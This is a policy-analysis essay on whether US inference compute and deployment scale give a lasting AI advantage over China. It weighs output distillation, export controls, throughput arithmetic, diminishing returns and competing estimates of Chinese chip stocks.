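# Inference compute and deployment scale as a national AI advantage that distillation cannot copy

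## Training, running and copying AI models

Inference compute is the processing capacity that a company or country has for running trained AI models. Some analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China expect this capacity to matter more than the quality of either country's best model, because a rival can train its own model on another model's answers and come close to the original without gaining any chips. The argument depends on how developers train and run AI models, and on what copying transfers from one model to another.

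### Training and inference

An AI model is a computer program that takes an input, such as a question or a page of code, and calculates an output. The output depends on the model's weights, which are numbers (billions of them in the leading models) that determine how strongly each part of the calculation affects the next. Training sets these weights. The developer runs examples through the model, measures how far its output is from the right one, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this a very large number of times.

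Most of the calculation happens in pre-training, when the model learns to predict the next piece of text across much of the public internet. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Developers then refine the model in post-training. They give it good solutions to imitate and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and the training process strengthens whatever led to correct answers.

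Inference means running a trained model to produce outputs. The weights no longer change, but every request requires a new calculation. Inference continues after training ends, for as long as anyone uses the model. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) reports that by mid-2025 the accumulated cost of running models had grown to rival, and in some cases exceed, the cost of first training them. Developers have deliberately added to that cost by having many recent models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, which makes them better at mathematics and coding but uses more calculation per question.

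Compute means both the processing capacity of AI chips and the amount of calculation they do. Training and inference draw on the same pool of compute. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI's chips had as much processing power as about 1.1 million Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip from 2023. Analysts call this unit the H100-equivalent. About 44 percent of that capacity, or some 480,000 H100-equivalents, went to running models, and the rest to training and experiments.

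### Tokens, instances and chip time

Language models read and write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives the rule of thumb that an English token is about four characters, so 100 tokens make roughly 75 words. Reasoning models also generate tokens that the user never sees, which OpenAI bills for too, and the visible answer can be a small part of the total.

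A model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token takes roughly two arithmetic operations for every weight in use. OpenAI does not publish the size of its GPT-5 model, but Epoch AI guessed that it uses between 50 and 300 billion weights for each token, which would mean 100 to 600 billion operations per token.

An instance is one running copy of a model working on one stream of tasks, such as one conversation or one programming job. Many instances can share the same chips and a single stored set of weights, and this sharing complicates the idea that every extra user needs extra hardware. Erdil works through the simplest case, a model that fits on one chip and handles short texts. To produce the next token, the chip has to read all the weights out of its memory, but a single reading serves all the requests it is handling at that moment. It also has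 to do the arithmetic, and this it must do separately for each request. The two jobs overlap in time, so the slower one sets the pace:

chip-seconds per token = the larger of (p × N) / (b × B) and (2 × N) / C

Here N is the number of weights, p the bytes per weight, B the bytes the chip can read per second, C the operations it can do per second, and b the number of requests it handles together. When b is small, reading the weights takes longer than the arithmetic, and adding a request takes almost no extra time because one read of the weights serves every request. As b grows, the reading time per token shrinks until it equals the arithmetic time at b = (p × C) / (2 × B). Beyond that point, each further token takes 2N/C seconds of chip time, and an operator with more requests does better to load the model onto additional chips.

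Measurements are consistent with this. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) summarises work by Zhuang and colleagues, who raised the number of simultaneous requests on one type of Nvidia chip from 8 to 48 and saw costs fall by a factor of 2.6, with diminishing returns as the load rose. A provider can therefore take on new users at almost no extra cost when its servers are half-empty, but not when they are full. Faster generation also uses more chip time. In a version of Erdil's model that spreads one AI model over many chips, generating each user's tokens as fast as physically possible takes about three times as much chip time per token as the cheapest arrangement.

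People use far more tokens when they delegate work to a model than when they chat with it. Someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day leaves the chips free most of the time. An agent, which is a model set up with software to plan and carry out long tasks by itself, can generate tokens for hours, and one person can run several. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its median researcher was using more than $600 of inference a day, at the prices it charges customers, and that researchers at the 90th percentile were using more than $7,000. By mid-August, its research organisation was getting 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

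In 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on its inference chips. Those chips, equivalent to 480,000 H100s, could do about 10^25 operations a day, enough for 10 to 100 trillion GPT-5 tokens. A second estimate, based on the number of ChatGPT messages, gave about 20 trillion tokens a day, and Epoch AI settled on a median of 19 trillion. It then estimated how many tokens make up a human working day. The figure is 240,000 based on the speed at which people think, about 380 words a minute, and between 800,000 and 8 million based on the tokens GPT-5 needed for software tasks of known length. Combining the two approaches gave about 7 million digital workers, or roughly 15 per H100-equivalent, with a 90 percent interval of 400,000 to around 300 million.

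The interval is so wide that the headline figure is almost useless as a headcount, and the figure covers only tasks that 2025 models could do. The calculation is more useful for comparing countries. If the model and task stay the same and the chips are busy, doubling the chips doubles the workers. Most of the uncertainty is about tokens per worker and chip efficiency. To the extent that two countries run the same model equally efficiently on similar work, those unknowns cancel out, and the ratio of their workers equals the ratio of their chips.

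### Output distillation

Output distillation is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher, without access to the teacher's weights. The student's developer assembles a large set of prompts that target skills the student lacks, such as programming problems or questions in organic chemistry. The developer sends these to the teacher, usually over the same paid connection that any business customer uses, and stores the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning steps where those are visible. After discarding duplicates and mistakes, the developer trains the student to reproduce what remains, adjusting its weights until the teacher's answer becomes the likely continuation of each prompt. The developer can also use the teacher at a later stage, for reinforcement learning. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) explains that a developer can have a strong model grade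 the student's own attempts at hard problems and use the grades as the training signal.

Much distillation is ordinary practice. Companies distil their own large models into small, cheap ones, and OpenAI sells customers tools for doing it. The controversy is about copying without permission, which American developers have accused several Chinese laboratories of doing.

Distillation gives the student's owner the teacher's behaviour and a fair amount of its reasoning skill. The clearest public example comes from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used its reasoning model R1 as the teacher for several smaller Qwen models. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a student with 32 billion weights scored 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 percent. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the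 same three models scored 71.5, 62.1 and 33.8 percent. Distilling R1 requires only about 4 billion tokens of data, which is well under an hour's output for OpenAI in 2025 if the estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is roughly right.

These scores probably overstate the students' abilities somewhat. Epoch AI warns that distilled models may do well on the tests their makers had in mind and worse elsewhere, such as on questions that require a lot of factual recall. It also doubts that imitation alone can produce a model that reasons well across many settings, since that normally takes large-scale, compute-intensive reinforcement learning on the student itself. Distillation also needs an existing teacher, which is why Bengio and colleagues conclude that it cannot directly advance the state of the art. A follower that relied on it alone would always reach new capabilities after the leader. Model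 parity, meaning that both countries have models of equal quality, is therefore a generous assumption for the follower, but it is the right one for testing whether compute matters in its own right.

Distillation gives the student's owner a file of weights, but no chips, electricity or data centres to run it, and none of the teacher's customers. Every token the student generates takes chip time according to the same formula as before. Distillation can still save the follower compute in two ways. The teacher's owner supplies the compute that generates the training data, which, as CNAS points out, frees the follower's own chips for other uses. And a student with fewer weights than its teacher has a smaller N, so each token takes less chip time. The follower can then generate more tokens with the same chips, if the smaller model is good enough for the work.

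An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own chips. A rival doesn't need to distill such a model, but still needs chips to run it.

### Export controls and the claim about compute

Export controls forbid the sale of certain goods abroad or require a government licence for it. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, issued controls that Berkeley Lab's export control office called "unprecedented", aimed at China's semiconductor, advanced computing and supercomputer industries. The stated purposes were to keep the American lead in chips and AI and to slow China's progress, including in military uses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), the bureau tightened the limits in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for China that fell just below them, and in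 2024 it added the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips depend on. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a licensing system for chip sales to most of the world. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, and in August approved sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had modified to comply with earlier rules, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. The United States still bans sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, and in November 2026 a new rule extended the controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

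Chinese companies have built strong models despite these controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how this could happen even if the controls are working, by comparing AI development to manufacturing. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it cannot make many products, or large numbers of any of them. Similarly, even American companies spend only a fraction of their compute on training their leading models, so a country with much less compute can set aside enough for one good training run. It runs short afterwards, when it needs compute to experiment widely, support many competing developers, and serve a whole economy.

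The commentary describes AI systems as "virtual employees", like remote colleagues one never meets in person. It says the United States has roughly ten times China's compute and can therefore use proportionally more of these employees in drug discovery, logistics, industrial robotics and AI research. (The accompanying chart puts the US share at 77 percent and China's at 12, a ratio of about six to one.) The commentary argues that the extra work raises productivity and speeds up innovation, and that the advantage compounds.

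Suppose two countries have equally good models, but the leader has ten times as many chips as the follower. The leader can then do about ten times as much AI work at once. Distillation cannot close that gap, because it copies only the model. The claim is that, over the years, the extra work makes the leader richer, better armed and faster at research, and that the follower stays behind even though its models are just as good.

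Greater inference compute gives a country a lasting advantage only if the compute gap persists and still matters when both sides have equally good models. The country with less compute can try to close the gap by buying, smuggling, renting or manufacturing chips, or by learning to get more out of the ones it has. Even if the gap lasts, ten times as many AI workers are worth ten times as much only if there is equally useful work for all of them.

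## The argument in theory, and what it assumes

### From reasoning models to virtual employees

Analysts first applied the argument to research teams and only later to whole economies. In late 2024, soon after the first reasoning models came out, Jordan Schneider interviewed Lennart Heim, who studied AI hardware at RAND, and Chris Miller, who wrote *Chip War*. The interview, *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, was for ChinaTalk, Schneider's newsletter and podcast on China and technology. Test-time compute is the compute a model uses while answering. Schneider wanted to know what reasoning models meant for export controls, which he and Miller had earlier discussed mainly in terms of training.

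Heim answered that when a model takes ten seconds over a query instead of one, it ties up chips for longer, so a country short of chips might serve 1 million people instead of 10 million. Fewer users bring in less data to train on and less revenue to spend on the next round of chips. Heim conceded that Chinese state subsidies could partly make up for the missing revenue. He also said that a developer with ten times its competitor's compute has, in effect, ten times as many AI agents helping with its research.

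By the following April, Heim had extended this remark to a country's whole economy. In *Chinese AI Will Match America's*, a commentary that RAND republished on 2 May 2025, he predicted that Chinese models would catch up within the year and asked whether that would matter. He compared AI development to manufacturing and AI systems to "virtual employees". In his factory analogy, an owner of ten factories spreads fixed costs over more output than an owner of one, which lowers the cost of each unit and leaves more money to try new products.

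Training a model takes a fixed amount of compute, however much a country has, so it can widen the gap in what is left for running models. In a made-up example, the leader has 10 units of compute, the follower has 1, and training a competitive model takes half a unit. The leader has 9.5 units left and the follower has 0.5, so a gap of 10 to 1 in total compute becomes 19 to 1 in inference compute. If the follower instead distils its model from the leader's, using only a tenth of a unit, it has 0.9 left and the gap shrinks to about 10.6 to 1.

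Others have since treated compute as central to the rivalry, though not always for Heim's reason. In *Why America Wins*, AI Futures Project's commentary on its own AI race scenario, a follower that steals weights and algorithms still falls short for lack of compute. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* proposes compute as the main unit for measuring the technological competition. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) measures a country's power in agentic AI in zettaFLOPS, a unit of 10^21 operations per second, but also counts the country's frontier models. Feith, in *AI American Dream*, expects compute to be decisive because it allows larger models, more experiments and wider deployment. Heim goes further, because he thinks the advantage would survive even if the follower's models were just as good.

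In May 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published *2028*, a policy paper that divides the competition with China into four fronts: the intelligence of the models, their adoption at home, the distribution of AI products abroad, and resilience, meaning political stability through the economic transition. The paper ranks intelligence highest, arguing that the most capable models will have the largest geopolitical effects and win the most customers. Its example is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together by itself. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one. Many weaker models would be no substitute if none of them could find the vulnerabilities.

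The paper adds that intelligence alone is not enough, and it treats compute as an input to every front. But in one of its two scenarios for 2028, China has slightly weaker models and a weak chip industry, and the balance of power still shifts in its favour because it adopts AI faster across its economy and armed forces. It does this partly with American chips bought under licence, smuggled or rented abroad. Heim expects the country with more compute to get more use out of AI, while Anthropic thinks a determined government could do so with less. Anthropic has a stake in the question because it sells access to frontier models, and the tighter limits it recommends on Chinese compute and distillation would hold back its competitors.

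### Five premises

Heim does not set out his argument formally, but it needs five premises:

1. Models converge. The follower's models are, or soon will be, about as good as the leader's.
2. Instances scale with compute. Ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies.
3. More instances yield more value, roughly in proportion.
4. The gap in compute persists for long enough to matter.
5. The follower cannot get compute another way, for example by smuggling chips or renting them abroad.

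American and Chinese models had not fully converged by May 2026, when Anthropic estimated that American systems were at least several months ahead. It argued that the right policies could extend that lead to 12 to 24 months. After the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a strong open-weight model, that summer, Schneider put the gap at five or six months, speaking in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*. He expects models to converge over time, because a rival can steal weights, copy methods and make its own training data. Elly Rostoum, writing for CEPA, a transatlantic policy institute, described the two countries' models as nearing parity and called compute the deciding factor.

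Parity may also be worth less to the follower than it sounds, because a model's weights are of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run it at full strength. In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) expects that if developers kept increasing the compute that models use while answering, open-weight models and the security of closed models' weights would become somewhat less important, and the first human-level models would have less impact.

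How long the gap will last depends partly on the number of chip factories. Schneider is confident about the next five years because the plants and machine tools that will make the chips are already known, and he expects a ratio of between 10 and 13 to 1 throughout. Rostoum thinks restrictions give American companies a handful of years before China can manage without them. The two views are close, and neither supports a permanent advantage. If the gap lasts five or ten years, the leader has to use it to gain something more lasting, such as a richer economy or better technology. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026) judge in *The Compute Coalition* that China will not run short of electricity or building sites for the chips it can make, so electricity should not prolong the gap either.

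The premise that the follower has no other source of compute looks weakest in practice. Heim himself raised the main objection in 2024, which is that a chip in another country is as useful as one at home if the owner will rent it out. He used to ask people in interviews how they would get around export controls if they were China, and surprisingly few mentioned cloud computing. But rented chips are a better substitute for commercial use than for military use. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a government whose armed forces depend on foreign compute could lose access in a crisis, when it needs the compute most.

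Sebastian Mallaby, who interviewed Schneider, made a different objection, which is that companies outside China can run Chinese open-weight models on American clouds, so China's shortage of chips does not stop its models from spreading. He is right, and this could cost American developers a lot of revenue. But it does not give China more AI workers, because those chips are running the models for companies outside China.

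### How many instances a country can run

The premise that instances scale with compute is largely arithmetic. Each token takes about two operations for every parameter (another word for a weight) that the model uses, so

instances = (chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation) / (2 × active parameters × tokens per second per instance)

Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful calculation. Active parameters are the ones the model uses for each token, which may be a small fraction of the total. Halving the active parameters doubles the number of instances. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* explains that Chinese developers have relied heavily on mixture-of-experts designs, which activate only some parameters at a time, to make up for their shortage of compute.

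A country with 1 million H100-equivalents, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, would have 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^20 useful operations per second, assuming 30 percent utilisation. A model with 37 billion active parameters, the same as DeepSeek's R1, needs about two operations per active parameter for each token. At 50 tokens per second, each instance needs 2 × 37 × 10^9 × 50 = 3.7 × 10^12 operations per second. The country could therefore run about 80 million instances at once, or 80 per chip. A follower with a tenth of the chips could run about 8 million.

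An instance that wrote 50 tokens per second around the clock would produce 4.3 million tokens a day. By Epoch AI's range for the tokens in a day of software work, that might be the work of anywhere from half a person to five people, so one instance can't be counted as one worker.

Eighty million is also an upper bound, because the formula counts only arithmetic. To write each token, a chip must also read the KV cache, a stored record of the conversation so far. Requests on the same chip can share one reading of the weights, but each has its own cache. The longer the conversation, the more time the chip spends reading and the longer its processors sit idle. Somala's *Ban the H20* puts utilisation at about 10 percent while a model is writing, compared with 30 to 50 percent in training. At 10 percent, the 80 million instances become 27 million.

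The limit is much tighter for agents. According to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), the cache of Kimi K2.6, an earlier Moonshot model with 32 billion active parameters, takes up about 280 megabytes after 8,000 tokens. At that rate, an agent working with 128,000 tokens of code and documents needs about 4.5 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it can hold fewer than 20 such caches. To write 50 tokens per second for one agent, the chip must read that agent's cache 50 times a second, or about 220 gigabytes per second. Its memory can deliver at most 3,400 gigabytes per second. That allows 15 agents per chip in theory, and four or five at the 30 percent of rated bandwidth that Epoch AI inferred from test runs. Operators can recover up to a factor of three by having a small model draft several tokens for the large one to check at once.

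The same article estimates what 3.4 million of Nvidia's newer chips could do if they all ran Kimi K2.6. At their peak speed for low-precision arithmetic, these chips could do about 4 × 10^22 operations per second. The simple formula, again with 30 percent utilisation, gives an output of around 200 billion tokens per second. Epoch AI modelled input and output processing in more detail and calibrated the result against 111 test runs. It got 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000 tokens of input per request, 6 billion with 25,000 and 500 million with 128,000. Much of the difference arises because the formula leaves out the work of processing the input. At 35 tokens per second each, the slowest speed that Epoch AI thought users would accept, the same chips could handle about 570 million short exchanges or 14 million long agent tasks at once.

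If memory limits both countries equally, their ratio stays the same, but the limits may be unequal. H100-equivalents measure processing power, which by Somala's figures has roughly tripled every two years, while memory bandwidth has grown by a factor of only about 1.6. Older chips are therefore better at inference than their processing power suggests. Somala estimates that a chip one generation old has perhaps 60 to 70 percent of a new one's inference performance. Nvidia's H20 has more bandwidth than the H100. A follower with many such chips would be less far behind in instances than in H100-equivalents. Export controls can also affect memory. Heim thought that restricting high-bandwidth memory probably limited deployment more than training.

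Somala also calculates that if China had 15 times less hardware but ran its models 30 times more efficiently, it could do about twice as much inference as the United States. But a 30-fold efficiency gap is unlikely to last. Somala bases it on DeepSeek's R1, which cost about 27 times less to run than OpenAI's o1, and R1 is an open-weight model that American companies can run too. More efficient models help the follower catch up only until the leader adopts the same methods.

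### What ten times as many instances are worth

Heim writes that the United States can field "proportionally more AI employees", and apart from these complications the formula supports this. But those employees may not be worth proportionally more, because a country with few instances will use them on its most valuable tasks first and give up the tasks that matter least.

Suppose each country ranks its possible AI tasks by value and divides them into equal-sized batches, with the first batch worth 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on. A follower that can complete only one batch gets 1 unit of value. A leader that can complete ten gets 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/10, or about 2.9 units, so it does ten times as much work for about three times the benefit.

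More generally, we can model value as proportional to N^a, where N is the number of instances and a determines how quickly returns diminish. If a = 1, they do not diminish. With ten times as many instances, the leader gets 10^a times as much value. The exponents in the table are illustrations, not estimates for any real economy.

| a | Leader's value relative to the follower's, with 10 times the instances | Value of one extra instance to the follower, relative to its value to the leader |
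|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.2 | 1.6 | 6.3 |

The right-hand column can be checked against prices. If returns diminish quickly, an extra chip is worth more to the follower than to the leader, so the follower should be willing to pay more for it. In 2024, Miller was puzzled to hear that renting AI chips cost less in China than in the United States. He also noticed that Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu had not increased their investment as steadily as American technology companies had. He thought that either China was not short of chips or demand was lower than people expected. Somala points to a glut left over from 2023, when many Chinese firms bought chips to build their own models and then gave up. In either case, a lack of compute was not yet holding China back.

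That seems to have changed by early 2026. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* quotes a Chinese AI leader named Lin as saying that daily demand already took up "the vast majority of our compute". He said American companies were meanwhile putting massive resources into next-generation research.

Lin's complaint is also evidence against the idea that a follower does its most valuable tasks first. He regarded research as the critical use of compute, but it got only what was left over. A market ranks tasks by what customers will pay. Epoch AI expects that in a shortage, prices for the largest models will rise until mainly the most productive uses, such as coding, can justify them, while everyday users move to smaller models. But a government may have other priorities. Miller thought that Beijing was trying to steer scarce compute towards robotics and industry and away from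 consumer products. He doubted that this would work well, because developers learn much of what they know from consumer and business products. If the follower allocates its compute worse than the leader does, the leader's advantage is larger than the table suggests.

The exponent also depends on how much work AI already does. Epoch AI noted that the world's workforce was about two orders of magnitude larger than the 7 million digital workers it thought OpenAI could run. With so few AI workers, there is plenty of useful work left, so the tenth batch of tasks may be worth nearly as much as the first, and a may be close to 1. As AI workers multiply and the most valuable tasks run out, a should fall, unless better models keep opening up new kinds of work. This is a problem for Heim's argument, because value is most likely to be proportional to the amount of AI work while AI does only a small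 share of a country's work, which is also when a tenfold lead in AI work adds least to national power.

### Volume tasks and threshold tasks

A single exponent for a whole economy hides large differences between tasks. Some are volume tasks, such as handling customers' enquiries, writing software for thousands of businesses or screening possible drugs, where value keeps growing with the amount of work done. Others are threshold tasks, such as translating an archive or finding the fault in a design, where work beyond a fixed amount adds little.

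Miller drew a similar distinction in 2024. He said that if AI progress were all about training, regulators could try to stop a rival from building a particular application, but when it depends on the infrastructure to run a model for a million different purposes, the issue becomes productivity. Heim replied that it depended, and later pointed out that many applications need little compute and still matter for national security.

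In the example of 80 million instances against 8 million, suppose a military planning task needs 100,000 instances for a year. The leader uses about 0.1 percent of its capacity and the follower about 1 percent. Both finish on time, and the leader's other 79.9 million instances make no difference to the result. If the task instead needs 20 million instances for a year, the follower would take two and a half years, even using all its capacity. For threshold tasks, then, a tenfold gap may have no effect, delay the follower, or cause it to fail if there is a deadline.

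Sometimes the threshold depends on what the other side does. An attacker trying to break into a computer system needs only one flaw that the defender has missed. If the defender searches the same code with more instances and fixes the easier flaws first, the attacker will need more instances to find one that remains. Anthropic reports that the Firefox team, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in April 2026 than in all of 2025. That advantage came from having a better model before others did. With equal models, it would have to come from searching more, which makes this a good example of why compute matters. Even here, the returns should diminish as the flaws in a given piece of software run out.

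A country's AI work will include both threshold and volume tasks. Suppose the follower gets half of its value from threshold tasks that both countries can complete, and half from volume tasks with a = 0.5. The leader, with ten times as many instances, gets about 2.1 times as much value (0.5 + 0.5 × 3.2). If the volume tasks have a = 1, it gets 5.5 times as much. If nine-tenths of the follower's value comes from threshold tasks and the rest from volume tasks with a = 0.5, the leader gets only 1.2 times as much.

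The mix of volume and threshold tasks probably differs between the economy and the armed forces. Heim's examples of drug discovery, logistics and industrial robotics are mostly volume tasks. Some of the military uses that worry Anthropic look more like threshold tasks. Anthropic reports that the Chinese military is buying DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Once the models can coordinate a swarm, extra instances do little for that swarm, so China would need more of them only if it had more swarms.

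## How much compute each country has

Most counts of American and Chinese chips give a lower ratio than Heim's figure of roughly 10:1. Researchers estimate the totals from company sales, customs records and lists of known data centres. Their estimates range from about 5:1 to about 13:1, mostly because they count different things.

### Counts by location and by owner

The chart in Heim's spring 2025 RAND commentary works out to a ratio of US to Chinese compute of 6.4 to 1, counting chips for every use from research to deployment. AI Futures Project estimated that in 2024 the United States had about 75 percent of the advanced chips suitable for AI and China had about 15 percent. It expected those shares to hold through 2027, even if China kept smuggling chips as successfully as before and made more of its own.

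The newest national figures come from customs records, which show where most advanced AI chips go because factories in Taiwan package almost all of them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported in October 2026 that 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including the chips China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, says the American share of new compute rose to 78 percent in the first half of 2026. It also puts China at 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only 10 percent of their processing power, which would make the average chip in China about half as powerful as the average chip elsewhere.

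The gap is much wider when compute is counted by owner. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) allocates chip sales to buyers and finds that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned more than 70 percent, and Google alone owned about 25 percent. The five companies' combined share had risen from 63 percent in early 2024, according to a separate Epoch AI calculation.

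| Source | What it counts | United States | China | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | Advanced AI chips, 2024 | 75% | 15% | 5 |
| RAND | Total compute, spring 2025 | 77% | 12% | 6.4 |
| Epoch AI | Compute by location, acquired since 2022 | 72% | 10% | 7 |
| Epoch AI | Compute by owner, end of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% | about 13 |

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) uses a ratio of 9 to 1, which lies between the last two rows.

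ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts China's chips by origin, which explains most of these differences. It adds up every source of compute it can identify, through roughly the end of 2025, and gives a 90 percent range for each.

| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
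| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

The world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the time. Legal imports and Chinese-made chips make up about 7 percent of that. Adding smuggled chips raises the share to 9 percent, and adding rented chips raises it to 14 percent. Epoch AI's ownership count is the lowest estimate, as expected, because it leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and the smaller Chinese chipmakers. Its count by location is close to the 9 percent that includes smuggled chips, and AI Futures Project's 15 percent is close to the 14 percent that also includes rented chips.

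If the United States has 72 percent of the 20 million chips, or 14.4 million, its lead is about 8 to 1 over the chips inside China and 5 to 1 over all the chips that Chinese companies can use. The 5 to 1 ratio is the better guide to how many AI workers China can run in ordinary times. In a crisis, foreign owners might cut off access, so 8 to 1 would be the better guide.

These numbers are less certain than their agreement suggests. A second ChinaTalk article estimated China's compute from the work its AI industry does, and also arrived at 2.8 million. The two authors did not share results beforehand, but the second author concedes that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel out. Lists of individual data centres are even weaker evidence for China. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data cover few sites and China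 discloses little about them.

A different weakness of the American total is that it includes many chips that don't do the work of virtual employees. Google and Meta use AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* can't determine whether this uses more or less compute than the companies' AI laboratories or their cloud customers do. The owners could move these chips to other work if it paid better, which gives the United States a reserve, but the total overstates how many AI workers the country runs today. Sales figures also include chips that aren't yet in use, because a chip counts as sold when its maker delivers it to a server assembler, and it may take months to reach a working data centre.

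### China's official total

The Chinese government publishes its own measure of the country's compute in exaflops (10^18 operations per second). *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports a total of 788 exaflops in June 2025. By June 2026 the official total had reached 2,185 exaflops, with a stated utilisation of 71.4 percent.

Converting this to H100-equivalents depends on the precision of the operations. An H100 can do 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1,979 trillion on less precise 8-bit numbers. The 2025 total counted 16-bit operations. If the 2026 total does too, it equals about 2.2 million H100s, but if it counts 8-bit operations, it equals only about 1.1 million. The larger figure is plausible given ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million chips inside China half a year earlier, though the similarity is weak evidence that both count the same chips.

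The definitions appear to vary. The research firm IDC, which Tao cites, projected 1,037 exaflops for the end of 2025. A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed to a government speech that put the total for that date at 1,590 exaflops, about 50 percent higher. That gap is large for a forecast of the current year, and the simplest explanation is that IDC and the government were counting different hardware. A single total also doesn't show the chips' age, their memory, or whether they are connected into systems large enough to run the leading models.

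The utilisation figure is also hard to use. The national average of 71.4 percent probably measures how much of the capacity is occupied, so a chip could count as fully used while its processors sat idle waiting for memory. It can hardly be the share of the chips' rated speed that goes into useful calculation, since Somala put that share at no more than 50 percent even in training. Multiplying 2,185 by 0.714 and comparing the result with an American figure would therefore mix two meanings of "utilisation".

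### Processing power and inference capacity

H100-equivalents have a similar problem because they measure only arithmetic speed. The most important case is Nvidia's H20, which has about 15 percent of the arithmetic speed of the contemporary H200 because of American limits on processing power. Those limits did not cover memory bandwidth in the same way, and Nvidia gave the H20 a lot of it, so the chip can still generate tokens quickly. ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for inference.

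Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s before the ban of April 2025. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents. If each H20 counted as one H100, the chips inside China would total 3.1 million H100-equivalents rather than 1.8 million, and the American lead would shrink from 8:1 to just under 5:1. With rented chips included, it would be about 3.5:1. This rough calculation leaves the ratings of all other chips unchanged and applies only to generating text. Processing a long input takes a lot of arithmetic, so the H20's low rating is accurate for that work.

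Software and networking put China at a disadvantage. Huawei's Ascend 910C counts as 0.77 of an H100 on paper, but McGuire reports in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that DeepSeek's researchers concluded it performs only 60 percent as well. The newest chips may also be better for agents than their processing power suggests. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit processing power grew only 2.6-fold. Li's index accounts for memory and communication between chips. Somala had argued that older chips are better at inference than their processing power implies, but Li's result suggests that the opposite is now true for agents. If so, the country that buys most of the new chips has a larger lead than a count of H100-equivalents shows. The gap in H100-equivalents therefore overstates the difference for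 short conversations, because of the H20, and probably understates it for long agent tasks, because of the newest hardware.

### Stock and flow

Estimates of yearly production give much larger ratios between countries than estimates of the chips already in place. Compute stock is the chips a country has, and compute flow is the chips it adds each year. In a made-up example, the leader has a stock of 60 and the follower 10, and over the next year they add 50 and 2. Their stocks become 110 and 12, so the ratio rises from 6 to about 9. If they keep adding the same amounts, the ratio reaches about 11 after the second year and continues to move towards the flow ratio of 25.

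This happens quickly because most AI chips are new. Total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022 (Emberson, *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*). At that rate, about 70 percent of the compute in place at the end of a year is less than a year old. The compute sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, by a factor of about 2.5 a year (Josh You, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). If that continued, that share would still be about 60 percent. A lead in stock therefore gives little protection, because most of the gap would disappear if the follower matched the leader's purchases for two years.

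Huawei, China's largest AI chipmaker, would produce 4 percent of Nvidia's total processing power in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027, according to a December 2025 analysis by McGuire that Anthropic cites. The analysis assumes that Huawei makes 800,000 chips in 2025, 2 million in 2026 and 4 million in 2027. The 2025 figure was double the highest public estimate at the time. In McGuire's median case, Huawei makes half as many chips, and the shares fall to under 3 percent in 2026 and 1 percent in 2027. McGuire was arguing against selling China better American chips, and high estimates of Huawei's output weaken that argument.

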